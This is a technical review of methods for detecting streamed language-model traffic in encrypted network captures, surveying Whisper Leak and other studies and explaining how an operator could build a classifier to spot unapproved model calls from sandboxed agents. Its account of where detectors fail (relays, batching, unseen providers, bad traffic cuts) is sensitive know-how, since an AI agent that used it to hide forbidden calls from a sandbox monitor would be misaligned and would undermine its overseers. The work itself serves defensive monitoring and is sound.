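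Prompt caching shortens the wait before the first token. As Gu explains in a Stanford student project, a server can keep the results of processing one prompt and reuse them for the next prompt that begins with the same text. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced this as an official feature in 2024. An agent tends to send the same instructions and a growing history with every request, so responses to its later requests may start much sooner than the length of those requests would suggest. A detection rule that required a long wait before the first token would miss many of these responses.

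### How current services behave

Most of the measurements above come from models that their makers have since replaced. Nguyen and colleagues made nearly 10,000 recordings, mostly between April and July 2026, from services including ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Packets arrived in bursts separated by longer gaps, which the researchers treated as the application's rhythm. For streamed text, the median gap was 10 ms. An earlier simulation of model traffic had assumed one token every 100 ms.

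The gaps were also far from constant. Nguyen and colleagues measured how far one distribution of gaps would have to shift to match another, as a percentage of the average gap. The constant 100 ms generator differed from the recordings by 491%, while a simulation that drew its gaps from distributions fitted to the recordings differed by about 4%. They built that simulation on ChatGPT's traffic, though they report only slight differences between providers in streaming mode. A detector that looks for evenly spaced packets would therefore miss real streams, as would one tuned to a gap of 100 ms.

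Gaps of 10 ms are weak evidence of generation by themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found gaps centred on about the same value when a service delivered a finished image in one response. The image already existed, so the spacing must have come from the way the server or the network delivered it. The 10 ms gaps in ChatGPT's traffic may therefore not be the time it needs to write a token or a small group of tokens. The volume of data would easily distinguish a text response from an image, since text responses are far smaller.

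They also concluded that the burst pattern comes from the application, not the access network, because the gaps between bursts matched across Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G. This holds best for long gaps. For the wireless recordings, they needed a different method of finding bursts, which separated them at about one second and could not resolve the finer structure, where Wi-Fi and 5G had added their own delays. It is less clear whether the 10 ms rhythm of text is preserved equally well over a wireless link. This matters less to an operator who records traffic at the edge of a company network, because packets from the model reach that point before they cross the office Wi-Fi.

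Agents are harder to characterize. Nguyen and colleagues recorded a coding agent that turned a single human request into 24 prompts over 900 seconds. Its traffic mixed file-like transfers, orderly exchanges and irregular bursts in both directions. Apart from one large download, its responses arrived at a lower data rate than even streamed text answers. The researchers described this session but did not model it, so the traffic most relevant to a sandbox has been measured the least.

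### What the clock can show on its own

Timing is most useful for showing that the sender, not the network, is setting the pace. A file download runs as fast as the connection allows. Streamed video fills a buffer quickly, then pauses and tops it up at intervals. A model's answer starts after a wait and then arrives gradually over seconds, even on a connection that could carry all of it almost at once. An operator can see this pattern without knowing the model, the exact time between its messages or their size.

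Timing also gives a rough length. If the inter-token time is steady, the number of tokens is approximately

n ≈ 1 + (time from first token to last) / (inter-token time)

*Time Will Tell* (2024) studied this relation and used response times to infer private details of a request, with a reported success rate of 74.7% against GPT-4o over the internet. An operator who already knows roughly how fast the model is could use the same relation for the more modest task of distinguishing a reply of several hundred tokens from a brief status message.

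A pace set by the sender isn't enough to identify the sender as a language model. A server that relays sensor readings 50 times a second also sets its own pace, and would probably keep it more steadily than ChatGPT does. Neither the fingerprinting studies nor the two studies of speculative decoding tested their methods on such traffic. Nguyen and colleagues compared model traffic with downloads and video, which are among the easier kinds of traffic to distinguish from it by timing.

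Changing the size of messages usually has little effect on measurements of the pace. A server that pads every message to 1,000 bytes still sends each one when its text is ready. Grouping tokens lengthens the gaps between messages, but if the groups are equal, the gaps grow in proportion to the group size. At 20 ms per token, a 220-token answer takes about 4.4 seconds to arrive, whether the server sends 220 messages 20 ms apart or 44 messages 100 ms apart.

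## Training a classifier on sizes and times: the Whisper Leak experiment

An operator could write detection rules by hand, such as one that looks for a long run of small records arriving over several seconds. Alternatively, the operator could record many labelled examples and train a classifier on the whole sequence of sizes and times. McDonald and Bar Or, both then at Microsoft, did this in 2025 for 28 combinations of model and provider, to test whether an eavesdropper could tell that a user had asked a chatbot about one sensitive topic. Their task was topic inference, but an operator could train the same classifiers on the same measurements to detect model calls.

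### Collecting the recordings

The sensitive topic was the legality of money laundering. The researchers had a language model write 100 questions about it, from "Is money laundering illegal?" to one about how international law intersects with national laws. They sent each question to each service 100 times, which gave 10,000 recordings per service. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each, from a public collection of questions posted on Quora, a question-and-answer website. Some services had slightly fewer comparison recordings because their content filters rejected a few questions.

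The researchers repeated only the money-laundering questions. If a server stores answers to questions it has already seen, the answers to repeated questions come back faster, and a classifier could learn to recognize stored answers instead of the topic. McDonald said on a Microsoft podcast that this would have invalidated the results. The researchers therefore inserted extra spaces at random points in every question so that no two requests were identical. They also sent both kinds of question in shuffled order so that a slow hour at the provider would affect them equally. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to 1.0, a high setting that makes answers to the same question vary.

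The researchers sent the questions from Linux machines in the cloud through each service's streaming API and recorded the traffic with tcpdump, a standard packet-capture program. A full set for one service took about a week on one machine, or roughly one question every 28 seconds. From each answer, they extracted the lengths of the TLS records that carried application data and the times between the records' arrivals.

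The classifiers received nothing else about the exchange. Leaving out the uploaded prompt also kept them from using its length as a shortcut, since different kinds of prompts often differ in length. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the upload alone was enough to identify which of six categories a prompt belonged to 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

For each of five trials, McDonald and Bar Or drew a new set of 20 from the 100 money-laundering questions, set those aside with all their recordings, and trained on the other 80. The test therefore measured whether a classifier could recognize answers to wordings not used in training.

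This is a sensible precaution, but many of the wordings are nearly the same. "Is money laundering a crime?" might be in the training set and "Just out of curiosity, is money laundering a crime?" in the test set, and a model would probably answer both similarly. The comparison questions also covered many subjects, so presumably few asked whether something was illegal. A classifier could therefore have scored well by learning what a typical "yes, that is illegal" answer looks like, whatever the crime. Questions about bribery or tax fraud would have tested this. The closest the researchers came was an informal check that Bar Or described on the podcast, in which he asked about money and about laundering machines and the classifier flagged neither.

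Pouryousef and colleagues ran a harder test of this kind. They used six categories, including code generation and mathematical reasoning, with only ten prompts in each, and tested on prompts with entirely different content from the training prompts. Their classifiers averaged 67.4% accuracy using response traffic alone. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because choosing among six categories is a different task from spotting one topic. But the result suggests that response traffic carries some information about questions unlike those in the training set, and that near-perfect scores are much harder to reach on them.

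### Three ways to take in a sequence

McDonald and Bar Or trained three kinds of classifier, which differ mainly in how they represent an answer. Take an invented answer of three records, with lengths of 95, 93 and 96 bytes and gaps of 0, 20 and 25 ms, and suppose that the first two classifiers expect five records:

| Classifier | Input |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | Ten numbers in a row: 95, 93, 96, 0, 0, 0, 20, 25, 0, 0 |
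| LSTM | Five steps in order: (95, 0), (93, 20), (96, 25), (0, 0), (0, 0) |
| BERT | Six "words": size group 30, size group 12, size group 37, time group 1, time group 22, time group 31 |

LightGBM is a program that builds decision trees. Each tree sorts the recordings by a series of thresholds, such as whether the twelfth record is longer than 95 bytes, and each new tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. The researchers allowed up to 5,000 trees and stopped early when 40 more brought no improvement on a small validation set. They chose an input length that covered 95% of the training answers, filled shorter answers with zeros and cut longer ones. This classifier takes little compute to train, but it treats every position as a separate measurement. If an answer opens with one extra token, every later record shifts by one position, and the thresholds no longer apply to the same words.

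The LSTM (long short-term memory network) handles such shifts better. This neural network processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps. McDonald and Bar Or used a version that processes the sequence in both directions. It first converts each size and each gap into a list of 32 numbers, and at the end it gives more weight to the steps that best distinguish the two kinds of answer.

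For the third classifier, the researchers adapted DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT that had already been trained on English text. They divided the record sizes into 50 groups with roughly equal numbers of records, did the same for the time gaps, and added a new word to the model's vocabulary for each group. Each recording thus became a sequence of these 100 words. The idea came from Weiss and colleagues, who had given a language model token lengths in a similar way.

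Grouping the sizes can lose little detail, because each group holds about the same number of records, which makes the groups narrowest where most of the sizes lie. If nearly all the records fall within 15 bytes of one another, 50 groups can keep almost every size separate. BERT's limit on input length is a bigger restriction. It could take in only 510 of the new words at once, so when the researchers gave it both sizes and times, it received only the first 255 records of an answer.

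### Scores by service

The researchers trained each classifier on sizes alone, on times alone and on both together. They reported the median AUPRC over the five trials. For each set of features, this selection from their results gives the best of the three classifiers:

| Provider and model | Estimated tokens per event | Sizes only | Times only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
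| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 Plus | 4.4 | 99.0% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
| Microsoft, GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 81.6% | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Amazon, Nova Pro | 1.0 | 74.9% | 57.6% | 77.5% |
| Amazon, Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

All of these recordings were made before several providers added defences later in 2025, so the scores are a baseline for that year and do not describe current traffic.

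The highest figure in each row is the service's headline score, which ranges from 100.0% for Mistral Large to 71.2% for Nova Lite. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of nine results after seeing all nine on the test data. This makes little difference for Mistral Large, where sizes alone gave at least 96.0% with every classifier, but it matters more for Nova Pro, whose nine results range from 46.2% to 77.5%.

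McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 services exceeded 98%, but their table shows only 12 above 98.0%, plus OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini at exactly 98.0%. Seventeen services exceeded 97%, and 17 also had the best results in their separate projection for rare topics, so they may have confused two counts.

They also describe their data as highly imbalanced, but the money-laundering recordings made up 46% of the total, which is close to an even split. They put random guessing at 50%, but by the formula that Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, it would score about 46% on a test set with the same mix.

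The paper is unclear about that mix. Read literally, it assigns every comparison recording to training and validation. The test set would then contain only money-laundering answers, and every alarm would be correct. The researchers must have held some comparison recordings back. If they held back a fifth, as they did with the money-laundering questions, the test set had 2,000 true cases and about 2,340 others, so true cases again made up 46%. The four lowest scores in the table, between 46.2% and 46.6%, support this estimate because they are about what a classifier that had learned nothing would get. Nova Lite's score of 71.2% is therefore a moderate result, about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

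The bottom row of the researchers' table, labelled "Average", contains a more serious error. Most of its figures don't match the averages of the columns above it:

| Classifier | Printed average: sizes / both | Actual mean: sizes / both |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT | 96.8% / 96.8% | 90.2% / 90.7% |
| LSTM | 97.1% / 93.2% | 89.4% / 90.4% |
| LightGBM | 93.3% / 92.5% | 89.1% / 89.9% |

The printed figures are closer to the medians, which barely reflect the weak scores at the bottom of the table. The mistake changes two conclusions. BERT's actual mean on sizes alone is slightly higher than the LSTM's, although McDonald and Bar Or cite the 97.1% as evidence that the LSTM generally does best there. Adding times to sizes raised the mean for all three classifiers by around a point or less, whereas the printed row implies that it lowered the LSTM's by about four points.

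On average, the choice of classifier made little difference, but it could matter a lot for individual services. For Llama 4 Scout, hosted by Groq, BERT scored 97.3% on sizes alone and the LSTM only 70.0%. For a small Llama model hosted by Lambda, the LSTM scored 97.8% on sizes alone but fell to 76.3% when the researchers added the times. Adding the times can't have removed any information, so the drop probably reflects a failure in training. An operator who tried only one classifier and got a poor score could wrongly conclude that the traffic contained no usable pattern.

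### Sizes against times

Sizes were much more informative than times. Averaged over the 28 services, each classifier scored about 90% on sizes alone and about 70% on times alone. Times alone still did better than guessing. This surprised Bar Or, who had expected variation in network routes and server load to hide any pattern in them.

Combining packet sizes and times rarely helped. For 26 of the 28 services, the gain from the best result on either alone to the best result on both was less than one percentage point. The exceptions were Nova Pro, which gained 2.6 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, which gained 11. Haiku's sizes and times were about equally informative, but they must have carried partly different information to produce such a large gain together.

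Timing remained most effective where the provider grouped the most tokens. On all three Gemini models, times alone scored higher than sizes alone. At about 55 tokens per event, a 220-token answer from Gemini 1.5 Flash would arrive in four pieces, so a score above 80% probably depends heavily on the answer's length. Every classifier could measure length from the number of records, which is visible in both the sizes and the times.

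McDonald gives one reason to think the classifiers learned more than length. In live tests, the estimated probability that the topic was money laundering rose close to 1 while the answer was still arriving. He and Bar Or left these tests out of the paper, so there are no figures for how often or how early this happened.

The researchers suggest that the Gemini and Nova models resisted the attack because of their architecture or because they batched more tokens together. Batching can't explain Nova Pro's resistance, since they estimate that it sent one token per event. The attack also scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen models, even though they sent more than four tokens per event. Scores for the same model varied with the company serving it, and the attack on GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% on OpenAI's own service but 89.7% on Microsoft's. A classifier's score therefore depends on the whole system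 that produces the stream, including the software that packages the tokens.

Packet sizes don't always give better accuracy than timing. When Pouryousef and colleagues used response traffic to identify the category of a prompt, timing alone gave 55.4% accuracy and packet sizes alone gave 49.1%. They ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic there, so the internet added little noise to their timings.

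Their benchmark also included burst features, which McDonald and Bar Or didn't use. These combine size and timing by measuring each burst's total length, its duration and the gap before the next one. In a test of identifying one model out of ten, burst features alone reached 94.2% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for packet sizes and 66.5% for timing. All the features together reached only 95.7%. There were more burst features than any other kind, which may account for part of the lead. Still, they are easy to compute from a packet capture, and an operator could add them to the input of any of the three classifiers.

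### More recordings and more random answers

To find out whether more data would help, McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 recordings from GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, with 9.4 comparison recordings for every one about money laundering. That is roughly 11,600 money-laundering recordings, not many more than before, and 109,500 comparison recordings, over nine times as many as before. They reused the 100 money-laundering questions. The AUPRC rose for all three classifiers as they were trained on larger portions of this collection, and BERT did clearly better than the others. Microsoft therefore describes the main results as a baseline that an attacker with more data could exceed.

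The scores from this larger collection aren't comparable with those in the main table because the mix of recordings differs. A classifier that catches 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others would have a precision of 97.5% on the original mix, but about 83% with 9.4 comparison recordings for each true case. The AUPRC of random guessing would fall from 46% to about 10%. A rise within the larger collection is meaningful, but a lower score there than in the main table wouldn't mean the classifier had become worse.

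The most useful detail for an operator is that the extra recordings were mainly varied examples of what the classifier should ignore. The experiment can't separate the benefit of these examples from the benefit of having more data, and the researchers did not test a wider range of money-laundering questions.

The researchers also varied the temperature on the same model from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. A higher temperature makes answers less predictable, which might blur the pattern. Scores were slightly lower at high temperatures, but the difference between the lower and upper halves of the range was not statistically significant (p = 0.0986). A difference at least that large would appear in about one experiment in ten even if temperature had no effect. The paper's text attributes this test to LightGBM, but the caption of its graph attributes it to the LSTM, so it is unclear which classifier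 produced the result.

Temperature mattered more in the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues. Their classifier identified models with 93.2% accuracy at the settings it was trained on, but accuracy fell to 75.0% when they changed the temperature to 0.3, and to 80.0% at 1.5. McDonald and Bar Or appear to have trained and tested at the same temperature each time. If so, the two results are compatible, because random answers still have a recognizable pattern, but a classifier can lose accuracy when the settings differ from those in its training data. An operator can't know what temperature a forbidden call will use, so the training recordings should cover a range of settings.

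### Reusing the method to detect model calls

For an operator trying to detect model calls, the experiment's main limit is that the comparison recordings were also model answers. A perfect Whisper Leak classifier would not flag the 11,716 answers to Quora questions, which make up more than half of the model calls in the data, and its output on any other kind of traffic would be arbitrary. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how well an operator would detect model calls, and lowering the alarm threshold would not fix this.

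The measurements and classifiers can still be used, since all three classifiers can learn any two-way distinction given labelled examples. The operator would label every model answer as a positive example, whatever its subject, and record ordinary traffic from the same network as negative examples, so the money-laundering questions would be unnecessary.

McDonald and Bar Or held out whole questions because they wanted to detect a topic in new wordings. An operator wants to detect services that are missing from the training data, so the operator's test should hold out whole providers. It should also hold out some kinds of harmless traffic, since a real network will carry applications the operator never recorded.

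It is uncertain how well the classifiers would do on such a test. Bar Or expects that an attacker might have to train a separate classifier for each target model, because the models behave so differently. The paper reports no attempt to train on one service and test on another. Needing a classifier for each model would be a bigger problem for an operator watching a sandbox, who doesn't know which model an agent will try to reach, than for an eavesdropper, who can choose one service and study it for a week. Presence detection may transfer more easily, since it depends less on how each model behaves, but the experiment provides no evidence either way.

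The recordings were also simpler than an operator's would be, because each contained one complete answer to one short question. An agent may send many requests over the same connection, with long instructions and pauses while its tools run, so the operator would first have to work out where each answer begins. Long instructions can also affect the answers. When Pouryousef and colleagues wrapped their prompts in additional instructions, their accuracy at identifying models fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. An operator would therefore need recordings of real agents as well as single questions.

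In their study of unapproved agents, Canale and Soulis argue that any detector that ignores the identity of the remote service will confuse an agent with an ordinary script that behaves identically. They accept, however, that the pattern of a streamed answer might separate real agents from real automation. Their experiments tested only simpler rules, based on which programs had open connections and launched command shells. They leave building a detector based on timing and volume, and testing it on real agents and automation, to future work.

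## Telling model streams from other encrypted traffic

A search of research preprints up to October 2026 found no study that trained a classifier to separate streamed model responses from ordinary web traffic. An operator who wants such a detector has to build it and measure its errors, using methods from studies of other classification tasks. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes the usual steps, which are to record traffic, label it, compute features, split the data so that the test data are independent of the training data, and then train and evaluate the classifier. The Whisper Leak results suggest that the choice of classifier usually makes little difference, so most of the effort should go into the recordings.

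### Recording and labelling the traffic

The operator should record training traffic where the detector will run, usually at the gateway between the company network or sandbox and the internet. On a laptop, the network card may merge packets before the capture program records them. A recording made at the model's server doesn't include the delays that the route adds. A detector trained on either recording would receive packets with different sizes and gaps between them at the gateway.

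A gateway recording doesn't show which program opened a connection, so the labels have to come from the client. Nguyen and colleagues ran their client in a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a program its own network interface, and recorded traffic on the virtual cable connecting it to the rest of the machine, so every packet they captured belonged to the program they were studying. An operator can collect training data the same way while also recording at the gateway. The client should log when it sent each request and when the first and last pieces of the answer arrived.

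The name of the app is a poor substitute for these logs. Montieri, Nascita and Pescapè (2025), in *From Prompts to Packets*, recorded the ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini apps on Android phones and labelled each connection with the app that opened it. During ten hours of text conversations with Copilot, connections to copilot.microsoft.com made up only 14% of the app's total but carried 74% of the packets. Another 27% of the connections went to a service that collects crash reports and usage statistics. If an operator labelled all of these connections as model responses, the detector would learn to flag usage reports, which ordinary apps send all the time.

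The researchers released their recordings as the *MIRAGE-GenAI-2025 Dataset*. An operator could find the connections that carried answers and use them as extra positive examples, but the recordings end in June 2025 and the licence forbids commercial use.

### Cutting connections into responses

Features averaged over an agent's whole connection would mix answers with uploads and idle time, so the detector should judge one response at a time. Here is a short stretch of an invented agent's connection:

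| Time | Traffic on the connection |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Client uploads 42,000 bytes |
| 0.1–1.2 s | Almost nothing |
| 1.2–5.6 s | Server sends 220 small records |
| 5.6–9.1 s | Almost nothing, while the agent runs a tool |
| 9.1 s | Client uploads 43,500 bytes |
| 9.2–9.6 s | Almost nothing |
| 9.6–10.2 s | Server sends 30 small records |

A simple rule is to start a new exchange whenever the client uploads more than, say, 500 bytes after the server has sent data. The response then runs from the server's next sizeable record to its last record before another upload. The 500-byte minimum prevents the client's small control messages from splitting an answer in two. Nguyen and colleagues similarly ignored server packets below 50 bytes when looking for the start of a response. On the invented connection, the rule gives one response of 220 records and another of 30.

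Splitting the traffic at silences is simpler but less reliable. A five-second threshold would merge the two answers above into one. A one-second threshold would split an answer whenever the model paused for more than a second partway through, perhaps to reason or search the web.

The upload rule fails when a client runs several requests at once over the same connection, because a new upload can begin in the middle of an earlier answer. An operator can then divide the connection into fixed slices of time and check only whether each slice contains at least one response. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* introduces AgentPrint, a classifier that also uses time slices as input. It counts the packets and bytes in each slice and combines slices of several lengths.

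Published scores rarely include mistakes made in splitting traffic into responses. Pouryousef and colleagues captured traffic continuously and then cut it using the logged start and end of each exchange, so their classifier always received exactly one exchange. An operator should run the final test twice, once with responses cut according to the client's logs and once by the rule. Only the second score describes the detector in use, and the difference between the two is the accuracy lost to bad cuts.

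### Why bursts carry so much

The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the most detailed comparison of features for this kind of traffic. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 exchanges. From each recording they computed 176 features, which are numbers describing packet sizes, directions and times, and dropped eight that never varied. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, used the remaining 168 to identify the model.

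To find out which features mattered, they repeated the test with one recording for each pair of model and prompt, or 600 in all. They trained the classifier on each family of features alone, then on everything except that family:

| Features | Number | Accuracy with these alone | Accuracy without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 168 | 95.7% | – |
| Burst | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
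| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Ordering | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the burst family is much larger than the others. Removing the burst features lowered the score by nine points, while removing any other family did not lower it. The small gains in that column are probably noise.

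Burst features link the amount of data in each transmission to its timing, whereas an average packet size or an average gap loses that connection. This matters for presence detection too, because several applications send small records but exchange them with the client in different ways. Judging by how these services work, their bursts should look roughly like this:

| Traffic | From the client | From the server |
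|---|---|---|
| Model response | One request, often several kilobytes | Hundreds of small records over several seconds |
| Remote terminal | One keystroke | One or two small records, almost at once |
| Live price feed | One subscription request | Small records for hours |
| Captions for a live meeting | Audio, continuously | A few small records between pieces of audio |
| Buffered video | One short request | Megabytes in a second or two |

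Researchers define a "burst" in two ways. Pouryousef and colleagues end a burst when data starts to flow in the other direction, while Nguyen and colleagues end it at a long gap. If the client sends only acknowledgements during an answer, which carry no data, the entire answer is one burst by the direction rule but may be hundreds by the gap rule. A presence detector should use both, because direction shows how data alternates between client and server, and gaps show the timing within the answer.

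Bursts would probably lose part of their benchmark advantage in presence detection. The smallest burst in a response was almost the same size every time a given model answered, and that size took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that fixed records such as metadata could cause this. The model's name is one candidate, because many streaming APIs repeat it in every message and a longer name makes each message longer. A constant size like this identifies a familiar server almost perfectly but doesn't help recognize an unfamiliar one.

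The researchers also estimated how much each kind of feature reveals about the model's identity. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. The sizes of response bursts supplied an estimated 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets supplied 1.68. Packet sizes alone gave 23.4% accuracy in this analysis, compared with 87.8% in the table. This analysis used only response traffic and removed features that largely duplicated others, so the 87.8% figure may depend on the uploads or on measurements that overlap with bursts, and is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy an operator could get from response sizes.

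For a presence detector, relative measurements are probably safer than exact byte counts. Useful ones include the number of records after each upload, the time they take to arrive, the ratio of the median record size to the smallest, and the share of the data that arrives in the first second. These should vary less between providers than envelope size does.

Nguyen and colleagues also found it useful to measure the share of each second's traffic that flows to the client, which ranged from 0% to 100% within their recordings. A text exchange moves from an upload-heavy prompt to a download-heavy answer. Video also has upload-heavy periods, because the player sends small status messages while it waits to refill its buffer. The detector therefore needs the volume of data as well as the share.

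The benchmark supports using burst features, but its scores do not show how well a presence detector would work. All ten models were small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers' own server sent each decoded piece of text as a separate event, whereas commercial services often group or pad theirs. The closed set of candidates included no other applications, and accuracy still fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty.

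### Choosing the harmless examples

If the non-model examples are all web pages, downloads and films, a classifier can score almost perfectly by flagging any connection that delivers small records for more than three seconds. On a real network, it would also flag price feeds and dashboards. Including such lookalikes in the training data helps the classifier learn finer distinctions, and including them in the test data shows whether it has learned them.

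Other server-sent event feeds belong in the set because they use the same message format as many model streams. Live logs, such as the output a build server sends while compiling a program, belong there too. They are among the closest matches to a model's answer because a log can begin after a short request and then deliver lines of text at an uneven pace for several seconds. Chat and collaboration apps add typing indicators and other people's edits, and telemetry adds frequent small messages, mostly uploads.

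Media streams are easy to distinguish from streamed text but harder to distinguish from image generation. When Nguyen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to stream partly finished images, the pieces arrived at intervals similar to those at which a video player refills its buffer.

Chatbot websites also load old conversations, check accounts and report usage, often using the same servers that deliver answers. This traffic is easy to overlook, but without negative examples of it, the classifier could learn to recognize the provider instead of the stream, and would then fail on a provider it had never seen.

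For a more controlled comparison, Montieri and colleagues gave ten prompts to each of the three chatbot apps, then sent the same prompts and answers through WhatsApp and Telegram on the same phone. With the nine text-only prompts, ChatGPT and Copilot mostly received less than 8 kilobytes per second, while Gemini's traffic often peaked at about 40. WhatsApp's traffic came in isolated bursts and stayed below 2 kilobytes per second, while Telegram's continued throughout but stayed below 1.

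This comparison is good evidence that the delivery method affects traffic independently of the words. But it covered only 90 minutes of traffic, and the researchers compared graphs of data rates without training a classifier to tell chatbots from messaging apps. A messaging app also sends a finished message all at once, so it is easier to distinguish from a model stream than a live log is. The hardest traffic to distinguish is what Canale and Soulis call a behavioural twin, the same program talking to a service without a model.

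Ordinary office traffic already contains model calls from browsers, code editors and email assistants, so using it as a source of harmless examples can mislabel them. The classifier then learns to ignore what it is supposed to find, and the test counts some correct alarms as false. Canale and Soulis published a catalogue with 184 entries for model services, including resellers and relays, which an operator could use to remove most known model calls. It would then help to inspect the highest-scoring connections still labeled harmless, since unknown model calls are likely to be among them.

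The set also has to be large. Suppose the operator needs a false-positive rate below 0.01%. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, the operator would need about 30,000 independent harmless connections without a false alarm, because if the true rate were exactly 0.01%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n connections would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 30,000. Connections from the same dashboard would not be enough, because they are far from independent.

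### Keeping the test separate from the training

Randomly splitting the recordings into training and test sets almost always gives scores that are too high. The classifier can recognize a familiar answer if the same prompt appears in both sets, or a familiar server load if both include recordings from the same afternoon. Pouryousef and colleagues avoided the repeated-prompt problem by testing on new prompts. They did not hold out days or providers, though holding out providers would have made no sense for their closed set of models.

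An operator needs to test the detector on providers, recording periods, prompts and some harmless applications that were not used to build it. With six providers and four weeks of recordings, the operator could train on four providers' traffic from the first two weeks, then choose the features and alarm threshold using a fifth provider's traffic from the third week. The test would use the sixth provider's traffic from the fourth week, with prompts and some harmless applications that appear nowhere else. Rotating the providers so that each is tested once gives six scores. For a sandbox, the worst score is more useful than the average because an agent could try any provider.

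If a detector does poorly on this test, the operator can look for the cause by running easier tests that change one thing at a time, such as using new prompts with familiar providers or testing those providers in a later week. A detector that fails only in the later week needs regular retraining, while one that fails only on new providers needs more varied training data.

Services from different companies can produce similar traffic. Canale and Soulis describe aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models from many providers through a single API. If an operator trains a detector on OpenRouter's traffic, a provider whose models OpenRouter resells may not be entirely new to the detector. The aggregator may also repackage the messages, so that the test measures the aggregator's format more than the provider's. The operator should record the route of every request and hold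 out whole routes as well as providers.

A detector should also be tested on agents that were left out of its training data. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of agents and trained classifiers to identify which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. In some teams every agent talked to every other, and in others a central planner coordinated the work. Accuracy was 83% when the training and test teams had the same structure, but 52% when the structures differed. All the agents used the same small model on the same server, so the change in structure alone was enough to cause the drop. Detecting whether model traffic is present is an easier task, but a detector trained on one coding agent could lose accuracy on another in the same way.

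### Chatbot apps

Montieri and colleagues came closest to building an application classifier for model traffic, but theirs only distinguishes chatbot apps from one another. They trained a small neural network on 60 hours of recordings to decide whether a connection came from ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. It reached an F1 score of 91.7%. When they blanked out the server's name, which most of these connections reveal at the start, the score fell to 71.4%. Recall for Copilot dropped from 97% to 52%, while recall for the other two apps barely changed.

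The network's input was the first 512 bytes of data in each connection, and it wasn't given packet sizes or times directly, so the lower figure doesn't measure how well traffic patterns work without names. In a TLS connection, much of that data is the opening handshake, where programs reveal details such as the encryption methods they support. The researchers also blanked out the name only during testing, after the network had learned to rely on it, so a network trained without names might have done better.

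Montieri and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of network traffic from such apps, in which Lyu and colleagues measured use of the apps on a university campus. That study also identified the services by server name, so neither would help an operator whose agent reaches a model through a relay with an unfamiliar name.

### Agents

AgentPrint uses only the number of packets and the amount of data in each slice of time. It identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866 and an accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 2% for random guessing. It also distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with an F1 score of 0.924. For instance, a web search produced one burst for retrieval and another for the summary, while generating an image produced a wait followed by a large transfer.

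*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* also reports results for an "open world", where the median F1 score stayed above 0.80. In studies of website traffic, an open world usually means that the classifier must reject many sites that were not in its training data. Here the unfamiliar traffic came from other agents, so the test still contained no video calls or software updates. The researchers also wrote prompts that made each agent use its special functions, because an email-writing agent that is asked a casual health question behaves like any other chatbot, and its traffic has little to identify it.

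These recordings captured a person talking to an agent on a provider's servers. An agent in a sandbox runs on the operator's side of the connection and calls the model itself. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from sandboxed agents over 3,114 runs on 20 kinds of task, including answering questions, writing code and attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. They gave each run its own network namespace and matched the packets to the agents' logs.

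They then tested 13 existing traffic classifiers, with network addresses hidden, on whether a run was benign or malicious. All 13 were more than 90% accurate, but seven of them found fewer than half of the malicious runs. The test contained 189 benign runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that always answered "benign" would be right 90.4% of the time. The counts below follow from the rates that Li and colleagues report:

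| Classifier | Accuracy | Malicious runs found, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answers "benign" | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

AWF was no more accurate than the program that never raises an alarm. Deep Fingerprinting, which researchers developed in 2018 to recognize websites, did far better, and Tik-Tok, the most accurate of the 13, made four mistakes in 209 runs. But detecting one more malicious run raises recall by five percentage points, so small differences between the classifiers mean little. A classifier that raised no false alarms in 189 runs could also still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.6%, by the same calculation that gave the figure of 30,000 connections above.

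The train-test split may also have raised the classifiers' scores. Li and colleagues divided the runs at random within each kind of task. The runs covered only 659 distinct assignments, with nearly five runs each on average, so the same assignment could easily appear in both the training and test sets.

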